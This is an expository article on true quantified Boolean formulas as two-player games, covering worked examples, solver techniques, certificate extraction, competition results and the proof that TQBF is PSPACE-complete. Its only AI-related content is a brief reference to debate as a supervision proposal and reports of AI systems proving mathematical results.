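# True quantified Boolean formulas and PSPACE-complete games as models of adversarial argument

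## What quantified formulas, games and polynomial space are

A quantified Boolean formula is a statement about variables that are each true or false, and it uses the phrases "for every" and "there is". Two people can argue over the formula by taking turns to choose the values, and it is true exactly when its defender has a way to win whatever the opponent does. Finding out whether the defender has one is among the hardest tasks for a computer with limited memory and unlimited time. So is finding out whether a player can force a win in large versions of several board games. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI systems by having two of them debate before a weaker judge. They drew an analogy between these debates and games of this sort, in which a claim's truth corresponds to a player's ability to win.

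### Formulas and quantifiers

Three symbols combine Boolean variables. The expression ¬x ("not x") is true when x is false. The expression x ∧ y ("x and y") is true when both variables are, and x ∨ y ("x or y") is true when at least one of them is, so this "or" includes the case of both. A clause consists of variables, some perhaps with a "not" in front, with "or" between them. Most formulas in this subject are clauses with "and" between them, for instance

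(x ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ z) ∧ (y ∨ ¬z).

The middle clause fails only when y is true and z is false, and the last fails only when y is false and z is true, so both hold exactly when y and z have the same value. The clause x ∨ y fails only when x and y are both false. The expression is therefore true when x is true and y and z are false, and changing only z makes it false. Checking the expression is quick once every variable has a value.

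Before the variables have values, the expression is neither true nor false. The quantifier ∃x ("there exists x") means that at least one value of x makes the rest true, and ∀x ("for all x") means that both values do. When every variable has a quantifier, the result is a quantified Boolean formula, which is either true or false. Logicians call the part after the quantifiers the matrix.

The order of the quantifiers matters. "For every lock there is a key that opens it" is true of any well-run building, but "There is a key that opens every lock" is true only if the building has a master key. In the first statement about locks, the choice of key may depend on the lock. Similarly, the formula ∀y ∃z [(¬y ∨ z) ∧ (y ∨ ¬z)] is true because z can be given the same value as y. If ∃z comes before ∀y, the formula is false, because the value of z must be chosen first, and giving y the opposite value then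 makes one of the clauses false.

### Games and strategies

In a game of perfect information, both players see everything that has happened and nothing depends on chance. Chess and Go are games of this kind, but poker is not. A position is a full description of the state of the game, including whose turn it is. A play is a sequence of moves from start to finish. A strategy is a rule that gives a player a move in every position that can arise, and a winning strategy is one that wins however the opponent plays.

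Two players alternately remove one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. With one or two matches left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three left, the player to move must leave one or two, and the opponent takes those and wins, so three is a lost position. With four left, the player to move wins by taking one match and leaving the opponent three. Positions can be labelled as won or lost in this way, working backward from the end, in any game that must end and has no draws. The labelling shows that in every position exactly one of the two players has a winning strategy.

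Now suppose Ann starts with three matches. She takes one, Bob carelessly takes one, and Ann takes the last. Ann wins, although Bob could have forced a win from the starting position. Her win is evidence that Bob made a mistake, not that three matches is a good position to start from. A spectator who saw only the moves and the result could easily conclude that it is a good position.

Ann has a winning strategy if there is a move for Ann such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a further move for Ann, and so on until she wins. The quantifiers "there is" and "for every" alternate in this statement. If Bob has two options at each of twenty turns, Ann's strategy has to handle 2²⁰ lines of play, a little over a million, but a single game shows only one of them.

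### Time, memory and four classes of problems

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by difficulty, measures how the work grows with the length n of the input. Growth is polynomial if some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, bounds it. Growth like 2ⁿ is exponential. For a machine that takes a billion steps a second, the difference looks like this:

| Input length n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
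|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

"Polynomial" is only a rough stand-in for "feasible", because a bound such as n¹⁰⁰ is polynomial but would be useless in practice. Theorists keep the definition because a polynomial procedure that calls another polynomial procedure is still polynomial.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of deciding whether Facebook contains 300 users who are all friends with one another. A list of 300 such users is a certificate that is easy to check, but nobody knows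 a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying every group. Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some values make a Boolean formula true, is also in NP, with the values as the certificate. It amounts to deciding whether a quantified formula is true when every quantifier is ∃.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomially bounded memory, however long it takes. The lack of a time limit makes a large difference because a computer can reuse its memory. A 100-bit counter, for example, can run through 2¹⁰⁰ values, which would take the 40 trillion years shown in the table. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, meaning 2 raised to some polynomial in n.

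Each class in the chain P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME contains the one before it. A problem in P needs no certificate, so it is also in NP. For a problem in NP, a computer can try every certificate one at a time, reusing the same memory, so the problem is also in PSPACE. A machine with s bits of memory has only about 2ˢ states, and if it returned to one it would loop forever. A machine that halts must therefore do so within roughly 2ˢ steps, so PSPACE is contained in EXPTIME.

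Deciding whether Ann can win a long game is not known to be in NP. The obvious certificate is her winning strategy, which is in general exponentially long. Whether every game she can win has a short certificate is a form of the question whether NP equals PSPACE. If the two classes were equal, every true quantified formula would have a short proof that a checker could verify in polynomial time, without an opponent to test it.

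### Reductions, completeness and generalized games

A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem's instances into another's that preserves the answer. Suppose the problem is to colour a map red, green and blue so that no two neighbours match. For each country, introduce three variables, such as "France is red", "France is green" and "France is blue", and one clause with "or" between them, so that France gets some colour. For each border and each colour, add a clause such as ¬(France is red) ∨ ¬(Spain is red). A map with 50 countries and 100 borders turns into a formula with 150 variables and 350 clauses, and some assignment of values makes that formula true exactly when a colouring exists. (If France comes out both red and green, either will do.)

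A fast method for satisfiability therefore gives a fast method for colouring maps, so colouring is no harder than satisfiability. Proving that a new problem is hard requires a translation in the other direction, from a problem already known to be hard into the new one.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time. Satisfiability and tens of thousands of other problems are NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for any one of them would yield fast algorithms for all of them. TQBF, the problem of deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply that P equals PSPACE.

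Completeness relates problems only up to a polynomial because reductions can lengthen the input, and for some purposes this matters a good deal. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that satisfiability with three variables per clause takes time at least 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. The new algorithm reduces the exponent from cn to the order of n·log log n/√(log n). Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that this yields nothing new for the travelling-salesman problem, because the reduction from that problem to satisfiability adds too many variables.

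Complexity theory measures how the difficulty of a problem grows with the size of its input, but an ordinary Go board has a fixed size. Each of its 361 points is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3³⁶¹ arrangements, about 10¹⁷². Because this number is constant, a table could in principle list the winner for every position, and looking up an answer would take a fixed amount of time. The 19×19 game is therefore as easy as any finite puzzle in the sense of complexity theory, which makes the classification uninformative. Theorists instead study generalized Go, in which the input is a position on an n×n board and the problem is to decide who wins. Results about generalized Go describe how difficulty grows with n, and they do not by themselves imply anything about how hard the 19×19 board is for a given player.

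### Which classes are known to differ

Of the four classes, only P and EXPTIME have been proved different from each other. The proof uses a kind of argument that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns introduced in 1965. It concerns the problem of deciding, given the text of a program n characters long, whether the program does not answer "yes" within 2ⁿ steps when run on its own text. A computer can solve this problem in exponential time by running the program for 2ⁿ steps. Suppose some program Q solved it in polynomial time. We could add blank comments to Q's text until 2ⁿ was larger than Q's running time. Q would then finish within the limit on its own text, and it would have to answer "yes" exactly when it does not answer "yes", which is a contradiction, so no such Q exists.

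It follows that at least one of the three inclusions between P and EXPTIME is strict, but nobody has proved which. Most computer scientists believe that P differs from NP, as Basu and Sabin (2026) note in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. P ≠ PSPACE is a weaker statement and so, if anything, more likely to be true, but it is also unproven.

Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved the best general result relating time to memory, which is that any computation of t steps on a multitape Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, can be done in memory of order √(t log t). The previous bound, t/log t, had stood for fifty years. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the new bound lowers the memory from about 25 billion cells to about 6 million. Williams divides the computation into blocks of b steps. The outcome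 of each block depends on only a few earlier blocks, so the final state is the root of a tree about t/b levels high with about b bits at each node. An algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024 evaluates such a tree in memory of order b + (t/b)·log b, and the two terms balance when b is near √(t log t).

Hierarchy theorems show that more memory solves strictly more problems. If every problem solvable in memory n could also be solved in time n¹·⁹, Williams's simulation would solve all of them in memory of roughly n⁰·⁹⁵, which contradicts the hierarchy. Some problems solvable in linear memory therefore need nearly n² time. Separating P from PSPACE would require proving time lower bounds above n³, n⁴ and every other fixed power. The proved gap is even narrower for randomized and quantum machines, which *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space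 t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) separates from linear memory only at running times slightly above linear.

P versus PSPACE was still open in early December 2026, after AI systems had settled many old problems that autumn. A proof that the two are equal would also have shown that P equals NP, and on 3 December Fortnow, on Computational Complexity, still described P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics. No proof that P and PSPACE differ had appeared either. There was therefore no known proof that NP differs from PSPACE, since it would also separate P from PSPACE. The remaining possibility is a proof that NP equals PSPACE, which would astonish most of the field. Scott Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) goes through the late-November results and lists no such proof.

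The closest result came on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of a matrix (the determinant without its minus signs) using only additions and multiplications takes more steps than any polynomial allows. But general computers can do more than add and multiply, and Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) finds no technique in the proof for separating the ordinary complexity classes.

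Experts disagree about how soon P ≠ NP will be proved. Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%, and wrote a day later that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. A proof would also show that P ≠ PSPACE, but it would leave open whether NP equals PSPACE, and therefore whether every winnable game has a short certificate.

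## Playing a quantified formula as a game and finding the winner

### The rules

Two people can play any quantified Boolean formula as a game. The exists-player picks values for the variables bound by ∃ and wants the matrix to be true. The forall-player picks values for the variables bound by ∀ and wants the matrix to be false. They go through the variables in the order of the quantifiers, and both see every choice as it is made. Once all the variables have values, the matrix is either true or false, so a game on n variables ends after n moves and never in a draw.

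Two small formulas will serve as examples throughout. Formula A is

∃x ∀y ∃z [(x ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ z) ∧ (y ∨ ¬z)],

so the exists-player chooses x, the forall-player chooses y, and the exists-player then chooses z. Formula B has the same matrix but a different order of moves:

∃x ∃z ∀y [(x ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ z) ∧ (y ∨ ¬z)].

Here the exists-player moves twice in a row, but this does not change the game in any important way. Mennicke (2025), in *Polynomial Space and Games*, restores strict alternation by adding dummy variables, for example ∃x ∀u ∃z ∀y, where u does not occur in the matrix, so its value does not affect who wins.

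### Why truth and winning coincide

The exists-player has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true, and the forall-player has one exactly when it is false. The proof is by induction on the number of quantifiers.

If there are no quantifiers, there are no variables left to set, so the game ends before anyone moves. The matrix is already true or false, and the claim holds.

Now suppose the claim holds for every formula with k quantifiers, and take one with k + 1. Suppose its first quantifier is ∃x. Setting x to true gives one formula with k quantifiers, and setting it to false gives another.

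- If the whole formula is true, at least one of the two shorter formulas is true, by the definition of ∃. The exists-player picks the value that leads to it and from then on follows the winning strategy that the induction hypothesis supplies.
- If the whole formula is false, both shorter formulas are false. Whatever value the exists-player picks, the forall-player has a winning strategy for the rest of the game.

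When the first quantifier is ∀x, the argument is the same with the players exchanged. If the formula is true, both shorter formulas are true, so the exists-player can win whichever value the forall-player chooses. If the formula is false, at least one of the shorter formulas is false, and the forall-player can win by choosing the value of x that produces it. This completes the induction.

Every formula is true or false, so exactly one player has a winning strategy. *Quantified Boolean Formulas* (Beyersdorff, Janota and colleagues, 2021) states this as a basic property of the game. The induction used to prove it also shows how to move. *QFUN* (Janota, 2017) defines a winning move as one after which the player who made it still has a winning strategy, and by the induction, the player whose turn it is has such a move exactly when that player can win.

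### All eight plays of formulas A and B

With three variables there are eight ways a play can end:

| x | y | z | x ∨ y | ¬y ∨ z | y ∨ ¬z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | true | exists-player |
| true | true | false | true | false | true | forall-player |
| true | false | true | true | true | false | forall-player |
| true | false | false | true | true | true | exists-player |
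| false | true | true | true | true | true | exists-player |
| false | true | false | true | false | true | forall-player |
| false | false | true | false | true | false | forall-player |
| false | false | false | false | true | true | forall-player |

The exists-player wins only three of the eight, but that does not decide anything, because the players choose which endings to steer towards.

In formula A, the exists-player moves last, choosing z. If x is true, setting z to the value of y wins. If x is false and y is true, setting z to true also wins. If x and y are both false, both values of z lose. The forall-player chooses y one move earlier. If x is true, the forall-player loses with either choice, but if x is false, it can win by setting y to false. The exists-player must therefore open with x true and then copy y. Formula A is true because this strategy wins whatever the forall-player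 does.

In formula B, the forall-player moves last and can give y the opposite value to z, which makes one of the last two clauses false whatever x is. All four of the exists-player's openings lose, so formula B is false, even though the table applies to it unchanged.

A small change to the matrix can also change the winner. Barbosa (2018), in *Other PSPACE-complete problems*, gives the example

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ [(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)].

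The exists-player wins by setting x₁ to true and then setting x₃ to the opposite of x₂. Removing the "not" in front of x₂ in the last clause lets the forall-player win by setting x₂ to false, because x₃ would then have to be both true and false to satisfy the last two clauses.

### Negation swaps the players

To negate a quantified formula, replace every ∃ with ∀ and every ∀ with ∃, and negate the matrix. (If it is not the case that some value of x works, then every value of x fails.) The negation of formula A is

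∀x ∃y ∀z [(¬x ∧ ¬y) ∨ (y ∧ ¬z) ∨ (¬y ∧ z)].

Negating the formula swaps the names of the two players but doesn't change the moves or results. The person who set x and z still sets them, but is now the forall-player and wants the matrix false. The new matrix is false exactly where the old one was true, so this person wins the same three plays as before.

Negating the formula is sometimes the quickest way to find the winner. Bun (2023), in *Savitch's Theorem, PSPACE, PSPACE-Completeness*, sets his students the formula ∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ [(x₁ ∧ y₁) ∨ (x₂ ∧ y₂)]. Its negation is ∀x₁ ∃y₁ ∀x₂ ∃y₂ [(¬x₁ ∨ ¬y₁) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬y₂)], which the exists-player wins by setting both y₁ and y₂ to false. The original formula is therefore false, and the forall-player wins its game.

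Seidl (2024) emphasises in *Models and Counter-Models of Quantified Boolean Formulas* that the solution to a quantified formula is a winning strategy whether the formula is true or false. The strategy belongs to the exists-player if the formula is true and to the forall-player if it is false. Satisfiability lacks this symmetry, because a single assignment can prove that a formula is satisfiable but not that it is unsatisfiable.

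### A recursive procedure for finding the winner

The induction translates directly into a program:

```
evaluate(variables, matrix, values):
    if variables is empty:
        return the truth value of matrix under values
    v    = first of variables
    rest = variables without v
    a = evaluate(rest, matrix, values + {v = false})
    b = evaluate(rest, matrix, values + {v = true})
    if the quantifier of v is ∃: return (a or b)
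    if the quantifier of v is ∀: return (a and b)
```

With n variables, the procedure may visit all 2ⁿ endings, and it has to evaluate the matrix at each one it visits. For 40 variables that is about 1.1 trillion endings, which would take about 18 minutes at a billion per second.

The procedure needs little memory because it works on one line of play at a time. For 40 variables, it stores at most one 40-bit assignment and, for each variable, which of the two calls is running and what the first one returned. When it finishes with v = false, it reuses the same memory for v = true. Storing the results of all 2⁴⁰ endings in a table, at one bit each, would take about 137 gigabytes.

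The amount of memory needed depends on how the algorithm stores the values chosen so far. Bun makes a new copy of the formula at each level with one more value filled in, so a formula of length m with n variables takes memory of order m·n. The version in East Carolina University's *PSPACE-Complete Problems* keeps a single copy and passes along a list of values, which reduces the memory to roughly the length of the formula. Both bounds are polynomial, so TQBF is in PSPACE, which is the easy half of the proof that it is PSPACE-complete.

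The procedure can save work by skipping the second call when the first already determines the winner. On formula A, trying false first each time, it then visits five endings instead of eight. It finds that both values of z lose when x and y are false, rejects x = false without trying y = true, and visits three more endings to confirm that x = true wins.

How much this saves depends on the order in which the procedure tries values. Suppose a true formula has 40 variables, 20 ∃ and 20 ∀, in alternation. If the procedure always tries a winning value first for the exists-player, it makes one call at each ∃ and two at each ∀, and visits 2²⁰ endings instead of 2⁴⁰. But reliably choosing a winning value first requires already having a winning strategy.

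### Strategies as functions

A strategy for the exists-player has to supply a value for each ∃ variable when its turn comes. The value can depend on the forall-player's earlier choices. It has no need to depend on the exists-player's own earlier choices, because the strategy has fixed those as well. A strategy is therefore a set of Boolean functions, one for each ∃ variable, whose inputs are the ∀ variables to its left. Logicians call these Skolem functions. In formula A they are

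x = true, z = y.

The forall-player's strategies consist of Herbrand functions, which take the earlier ∃ variables as inputs. In formula B, the winning function is y = ¬z.

To check a strategy, substitute its functions into the matrix. With x = true and z = y, the matrix of formula A becomes

(true ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ ¬y),

which is true for both values of y. With y = ¬z, the matrix of formula B becomes

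(x ∨ ¬z) ∧ (z ∨ z) ∧ (¬z ∨ ¬z),

which would need z to be both true and false. In general the exists-player's strategy wins if the substitution leaves a tautology, a formula that is true under every assignment, and the forall-player's wins if it leaves a formula that no assignment makes true.

We can also count a formula's winning strategies. *On Proof Systems for #QBF* (2026) counts two strategies as different if, for some choice of the ∀ variables, they give different values to some ∃ variable. Formula A has exactly one winning strategy by this definition. The formula ∀y ∃z (y ∨ z) has two, because z must be true when y is false but can be either true or false when y is true.

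The order of the quantifiers determines which inputs each function may have. In formula A, the function for z has y as an input. In formula B, it has no inputs, so z is a constant and cannot match both values of y.

Researchers also study dependency quantified Boolean formulas, which drop the single order and name the inputs of each ∃ variable separately. Peyrer and Pulina (2026), in *The QBF Gallery 2026*, give an example that, without a variable that has no effect on it, comes down to

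∀a ∀b ∃y(b) [(a ∨ y) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬y)].

The clauses require y to be the opposite of a, but y may depend only on b, so the formula is false. It would be true if y could also depend on a. The player who chooses y has not seen a, so the game no longer has perfect information. Deciding whether such formulas are true is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME is the exponential-time counterpart of NP, and it contains PSPACE and is probably larger than PSPACE.

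### One play against a whole strategy

In formula A, the strategy has to win two lines of play, one for each value of y. With 20 ∀ variables, it would have to win 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 lines, as many as Ann's strategy faced against Bob's twenty turns. A single win by the exists-player shows only that some assignment makes the matrix true. For example, formula B is false, but the exists-player wins whenever the forall-player mistakenly gives y the same value as z after x has been set to true.

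Playing more games against a random opponent adds little evidence that a strategy always wins. A strategy that fails on exactly one of the 1,048,576 lines has about a 99.9% chance of getting through 1,000 such games without a loss, but it loses every game against an opponent who knows which line that is.

A winning strategy can be short even if it covers a million lines of play. For example, if the matrix requires each of twenty variables zᵢ to equal the corresponding yᵢ, then the twenty functions zᵢ = yᵢ are a complete winning strategy. This one is easy to check, but in general, checking a strategy means showing that the matrix is a tautology once the functions are substituted into it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that, and tautologies in general have no known short certificates. So a short strategy is not automatically a certificate in the sense of NP.

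It is also doubtful that every true formula has short Skolem functions. If it did, a formula with a hundred alternating quantifiers would be true exactly when some short list of functions made the matrix true for every choice of the ∀ variables. That condition has only two quantifiers, and few complexity theorists expect two to be enough for every formula.

### How solvers avoid most of the tree

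QBF solvers are programs that decide quantified formulas, and good ones do so without checking most of the 2ⁿ endings. One common method is counterexample-guided refinement, in which the solver picks a candidate move for one player, searches for a reply that beats it, and uses that reply to narrow down the next candidate.

On formula B, suppose the solver first proposes that x and z are both true. A search for a reply finds y = false. From now on every proposal must survive y = false, which requires x to be true and z to be false. The solver proposes those values, and the search finds the reply y = true, which a proposal can survive only if z is true. No proposal can survive both replies, so formula B is false. In a formula with many variables, a few replies can rule out a huge number of proposals this way.

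Other solvers, such as DepQBF, learn new clauses as they go. Their reasoning rests on a proof system that Beyersdorff and colleagues describe under the name Q-resolution. It has two main rules:

- Resolution combines two clauses that disagree about an ∃ variable. From z ∨ C and ¬z ∨ D it derives C ∨ D, provided that the result is not trivially true.
- Universal reduction deletes a ∀ variable from a clause if no ∃ variable in that clause comes later in the order. By the time the forall-player sets the deleted variable, the rest of the clause that the exists-player controls is fixed, so the exists-player cannot count on any help from it.

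In formula B the variable y comes last, so universal reduction shortens ¬y ∨ z to z and y ∨ ¬z to ¬z. Resolving these two gives the empty clause, which nothing can make true, so the formula is false. This proof fails for formula A because z comes after y, so the rule does not apply to those two clauses. The rule does shorten x ∨ y to x, so the exists-player has to set x to true.

### Getting a strategy out of a proof

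If a solver answers only "true" or "false", the user has to trust it. A certificate, which is a set of Skolem or Herbrand functions, lets others check the answer. *The QBF Gallery* (Lonsing, Seidl and Van Gelder, 2015) describes generating proofs, certificates and strategies as a long-standing problem in the field.

By then, two groups had worked out how to extract strategies from Q-resolution proofs. In Valeriy Balabanov and Jie-Hong Jiang's method, which Seidl summarises, each use of universal reduction contributes part of a Herbrand function. The proof for formula B used the rule twice. One use deleted ¬y and left the clause z. If z is false, that clause is false, and the forall-player should set y to true to make the deleted ¬y false as well. The other use deleted y and left the clause ¬z. If z is true, that clause is false, and the forall-player should set y to false to falsify the deleted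 literal. Together, these moves give y = ¬z, the strategy found above.

The other method, by Alexandra Goultiaeva, Allen Van Gelder and Fahiem Bacchus, works more like a game. The opponent sets the outermost variables, the program simplifies the proof using those values, and the simplified proof gives the next winning reply. Both methods have corresponding versions for true formulas, which use "and" combinations instead of clauses.

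The QBF solver produces a proof, a separate program checks it, and a third program extracts the strategy's functions from it. An ordinary satisfiability solver then substitutes these functions into the matrix and looks for an assignment on which the strategy loses. If there is none, the answer is correct regardless of how the QBF solver found it.

*Solving QBF by Abstraction* (2016) gives an algorithm for extracting winning strategies from the proof trace of a refinement-based solver. The algorithm's running time and the size of the functions it produces grow only linearly with the length of the trace. If every proof in a system efficiently yields a winning strategy, then a formula whose winning strategies are all hard to compute cannot have a short proof in that system. *QRAT Polynomially Simulates Merge Resolution* (2021) describes this argument as one of the main tools for proving that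 some proofs must be long.

A certificate confirms a formula's truth value, but the formula may still misstate the problem it was meant to encode. *Concise QBF Encodings for Games on a Grid* (2023) suggests a way to catch such mistakes in formulas that encode board games. A person plays White, a certificate supplies Black's replies, and a program draws the board after every move. The person can then see if Black makes an illegal move or the formula counts a lost position as won.

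In practice, certificates are easier to obtain for false formulas than for true ones, even though the game is symmetric. Seidl attributes this to the input format. Most solvers take a matrix made of clauses, which suits proofs that the formula is false, while proofs that it is true are better suited to "and" combinations joined by "or". *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) implements protocols that convince a verifier of a formula's truth value without revealing the proof or winning strategy behind it. Its main experiments use false formulas because most of the available certificates were for those.

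### How well solvers do

The most recent public comparison of solvers is the QBF Gallery 2026, which gave each solver 15 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per formula. Peyrer and Pulina report that on 306 formulas with a matrix made of clauses, the winner, CAQE with the preprocessor Bloqqer, solved 154, and the eligible solvers together solved 188. On 376 formulas with other kinds of matrix, the winner, cqesto, solved 222, and the eligible solvers together solved 297. Raising the memory limit to 128 gigabytes made little difference, so time was the tighter constraint for these solvers.

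The previous winner, a version of CAQE, solved 231 of 377 formulas made of clauses, or 61%, according to *The QBF Gallery 2023* (Heisinger, Pulina and Seidl, 2026). The 2026 winner solved 50%, but on a different set of formulas from which more of the easy ones had been removed. The 2026 organisers dropped any new formula that every solver could solve within five minutes, whereas the 2023 organisers dropped a formula only if every solver solved it in under a second. The percentages are therefore little evidence of whether solvers have improved or got worse.

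The 2026 set included 64 formulas about Connect Four. Each has around 2,000 variables, of which only 20 to 26, on average, are ∀ variables. The simple recursive procedure would have to check about 2²⁰⁰⁰ endings for each formula, yet solvers decided 58 of the 64 formulas. Across the whole set, Peyrer and Pulina found no strong correlation between a formula family's difficulty and its number of variables, clauses or switches between ∃ and ∀.

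Before the competition properly began, thirteen solver configurations returned "true" for a Connect Four formula and six returned "false". The organisers had DepQBF generate a certificate, which confirmed that the formula was true, and they disqualified the six configurations that had returned "false". They later disqualified a seventh over a different formula. The seven included the four with the best scores in the track, and the best of them had solved 166 formulas.

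The six wrong answers probably had a common cause. Five came from configurations of one solver, HybridQBF, whose developers traced the problem to a particular build of a preprocessor called HQSPre. The sixth came from CAQE running with HQSPre. If more entrants had used that preprocessor, the majority could easily have been wrong.

Certificates still receive little attention. Seidl remarked in 2024 that recent competitions had no track for extracting solutions, and none of the five tracks in 2026 was for that either. Most answers in the results tables are therefore accepted because a solver reported them and no other solver contradicted them.

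## Proving that deciding quantified formulas is PSPACE-complete

Larry Stockmeyer, a graduate student at MIT, and his adviser Albert Meyer proved in 1973 that TQBF is PSPACE-complete. The recursive procedure shows that TQBF is in PSPACE. The proof must also reduce every problem in PSPACE to TQBF. These problems have little in common except that each can be solved by a program that uses polynomial memory, so the reduction works from that program. Given the program and an input, it produces a quantified formula that is true exactly when the program outputs "yes" on that input.

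The difficulty is keeping the formula short. A program with polynomial memory may run for exponentially many steps, and a formula that described them one by one would be exponentially long.

### Snapshots of a computation

A configuration is a complete description of a machine at one moment. It includes the contents of the memory (including the input), the place in memory where the machine is working, and the instruction it has reached. If s bits are enough to record a configuration, a machine that halts does so in fewer than 2ˢ steps, because it never repeats a configuration. For s = 20, this limit is about a million steps.

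Let Step(a, b) be a formula that is true when configuration b equals configuration a or follows from it in one step, where a and b each stand for s variables. The formula is short because a machine changes its memory only where it is working, so each bit of b depends on just a few bits of a. For a Turing machine, a suitable encoding keeps the length of Step(a, b) proportional to s. Because b may equal a, a computation that finishes early can repeat its final configuration for the remaining steps.

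We can also have the program erase its memory before it answers, so that every "yes" answer ends in the same configuration. The program then answers "yes" exactly when its starting configuration leads to that final one within 2ˢ steps.

### Why the obvious halving fails

Write Rₖ(a, b) for a formula that is true when a leads to b within 2ᵏ steps, so that R₀ is just Step. Any path of 2ᵏ steps has a midpoint, which suggests the definition

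Rₖ(a, b) = ∃m [Rₖ₋₁(a, m) ∧ Rₖ₋₁(m, b)].

This is correct but too long. The right-hand side contains two copies of Rₖ₋₁, each of those contains two copies of Rₖ₋₂, and so on down to 2ᵏ copies of Step. For s = 20 that makes 1,048,576 copies, as many as in a formula that listed every step. According to the lecture notes *CISC 462 — Lecture 22*, doubling the number of formulas cancels the gain from halving the number of steps.

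There is also reason to doubt that this definition yields short formulas. Its only quantifiers are ∃, so a short formula of this kind would be an instance of satisfiability. If a computer could produce such a formula in polynomial time for every program with polynomial memory, NP would equal PSPACE.

### One copy for both halves

Stockmeyer and Meyer's formula avoids the second copy by adding a ∀:

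Rₖ(a, b) = ∃m ∀p ∀q [((p = a ∧ q = m) ∨ (p = m ∧ q = b)) → Rₖ₋₁(p, q)].

Here u → v means "if u then v" and is short for ¬u ∨ v, and p = a means that the configurations p and a agree in every bit. The formula requires Rₖ₋₁(p, q) to hold both when p and q are the ends of the first half and when they are the ends of the second half, but it contains Rₖ₋₁ only once.

The formula is easier to follow as a game. The exists-player claims that a leads to b within 2ᵏ steps and names a midpoint m. The forall-player picks one half by setting p and q to its two ends, and the exists-player must then defend the claim that p leads to q within 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps. If the forall-player sets p and q to anything else, the "if" part is false and the exists-player wins at once. After k rounds the claim is about a single step, which Step(p, q) checks.

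For example, a three-bit counter that goes from 000 to 001 to 010 and so on takes five steps to reach 101 from 000, so the claim that it gets there within four is false. Suppose the exists-player names 010 as the midpoint. The counter gets from 000 to 010 in two steps, so the forall-player challenges the half from 010 to 101, which takes three steps instead of two. The exists-player now names 011, and the forall-player challenges the claim that 011 leads to 101 in one step. That takes two steps, so the exists-player loses.

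If a claim is false, at least one of its halves is false whichever midpoint the exists-player names, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. The forall-player can then pick a false half. If the claim is true, the exists-player wins by naming the configuration that the machine actually reaches halfway.

Each level adds m, p and q, which makes 3s new variables, and comparing them adds a length proportional to s. There are s levels, with one copy of Step at the bottom, so the whole formula has length of order s². (Writing out the variables' names adds a factor of about log s.)

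| Bits per configuration, s | Copies of Step with the obvious halving | Variables in the formula with ∀ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 300 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,200 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 30,000 |

For s = 20, the formula has 20 levels with 60 new variables each and one copy of Step instead of a million. Polynomial growth can still produce huge formulas. For a program that uses one megabyte of memory, or about 8.4 million bits, the formula would have about 200 trillion variables.

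The quantifiers of Rₖ₋₁ are inside the brackets, but they can move to the front because their variables occur nowhere else in Rₖ. Hadzilacos (2025), in *Restricted forms of TQBF that are PSPACE-complete*, notes that a polynomial-time algorithm can move quantifiers to the front in general. We can then turn the matrix into clauses by adding new ∃ variables at the end of the order to stand for its parts. For example, the clauses (¬g ∨ u), (¬g ∨ v) and (g ∨ ¬u ∨ ¬v) force g to equal u ∧ v. This lengthens the matrix by only a constant factor, and no clause needs more than three literals (variables or their negations). TQBF is therefore PSPACE-complete even for formulas of this restricted kind.

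### Where the halving came from

Walter Savitch had used the halving three years earlier to compare ordinary machines with nondeterministic ones. A nondeterministic machine may have several possible next steps, and it answers "yes" if some sequence of choices leads to "yes". Savitch (1970), in *Relationships between nondeterministic and deterministic tape complexities*, showed that an ordinary machine with memory s² can do the work of a nondeterministic machine with memory s.

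To test whether a leads to b within 2ᵏ steps, Savitch's algorithm tries every configuration m as the midpoint and tests the two halves recursively. The second test can reuse the first test's memory, which the course notes *14.3. Nondeterministic Space and Savitch's Theorem* identify as the key observation. Each level of the recursion stores one midpoint of s bits, and there are about s levels, so the algorithm needs about s² bits, or roughly 400 for s = 20. It is very slow, because with about a million midpoints to try at each of 20 levels, it may test as many as 2⁴²⁰ single steps.

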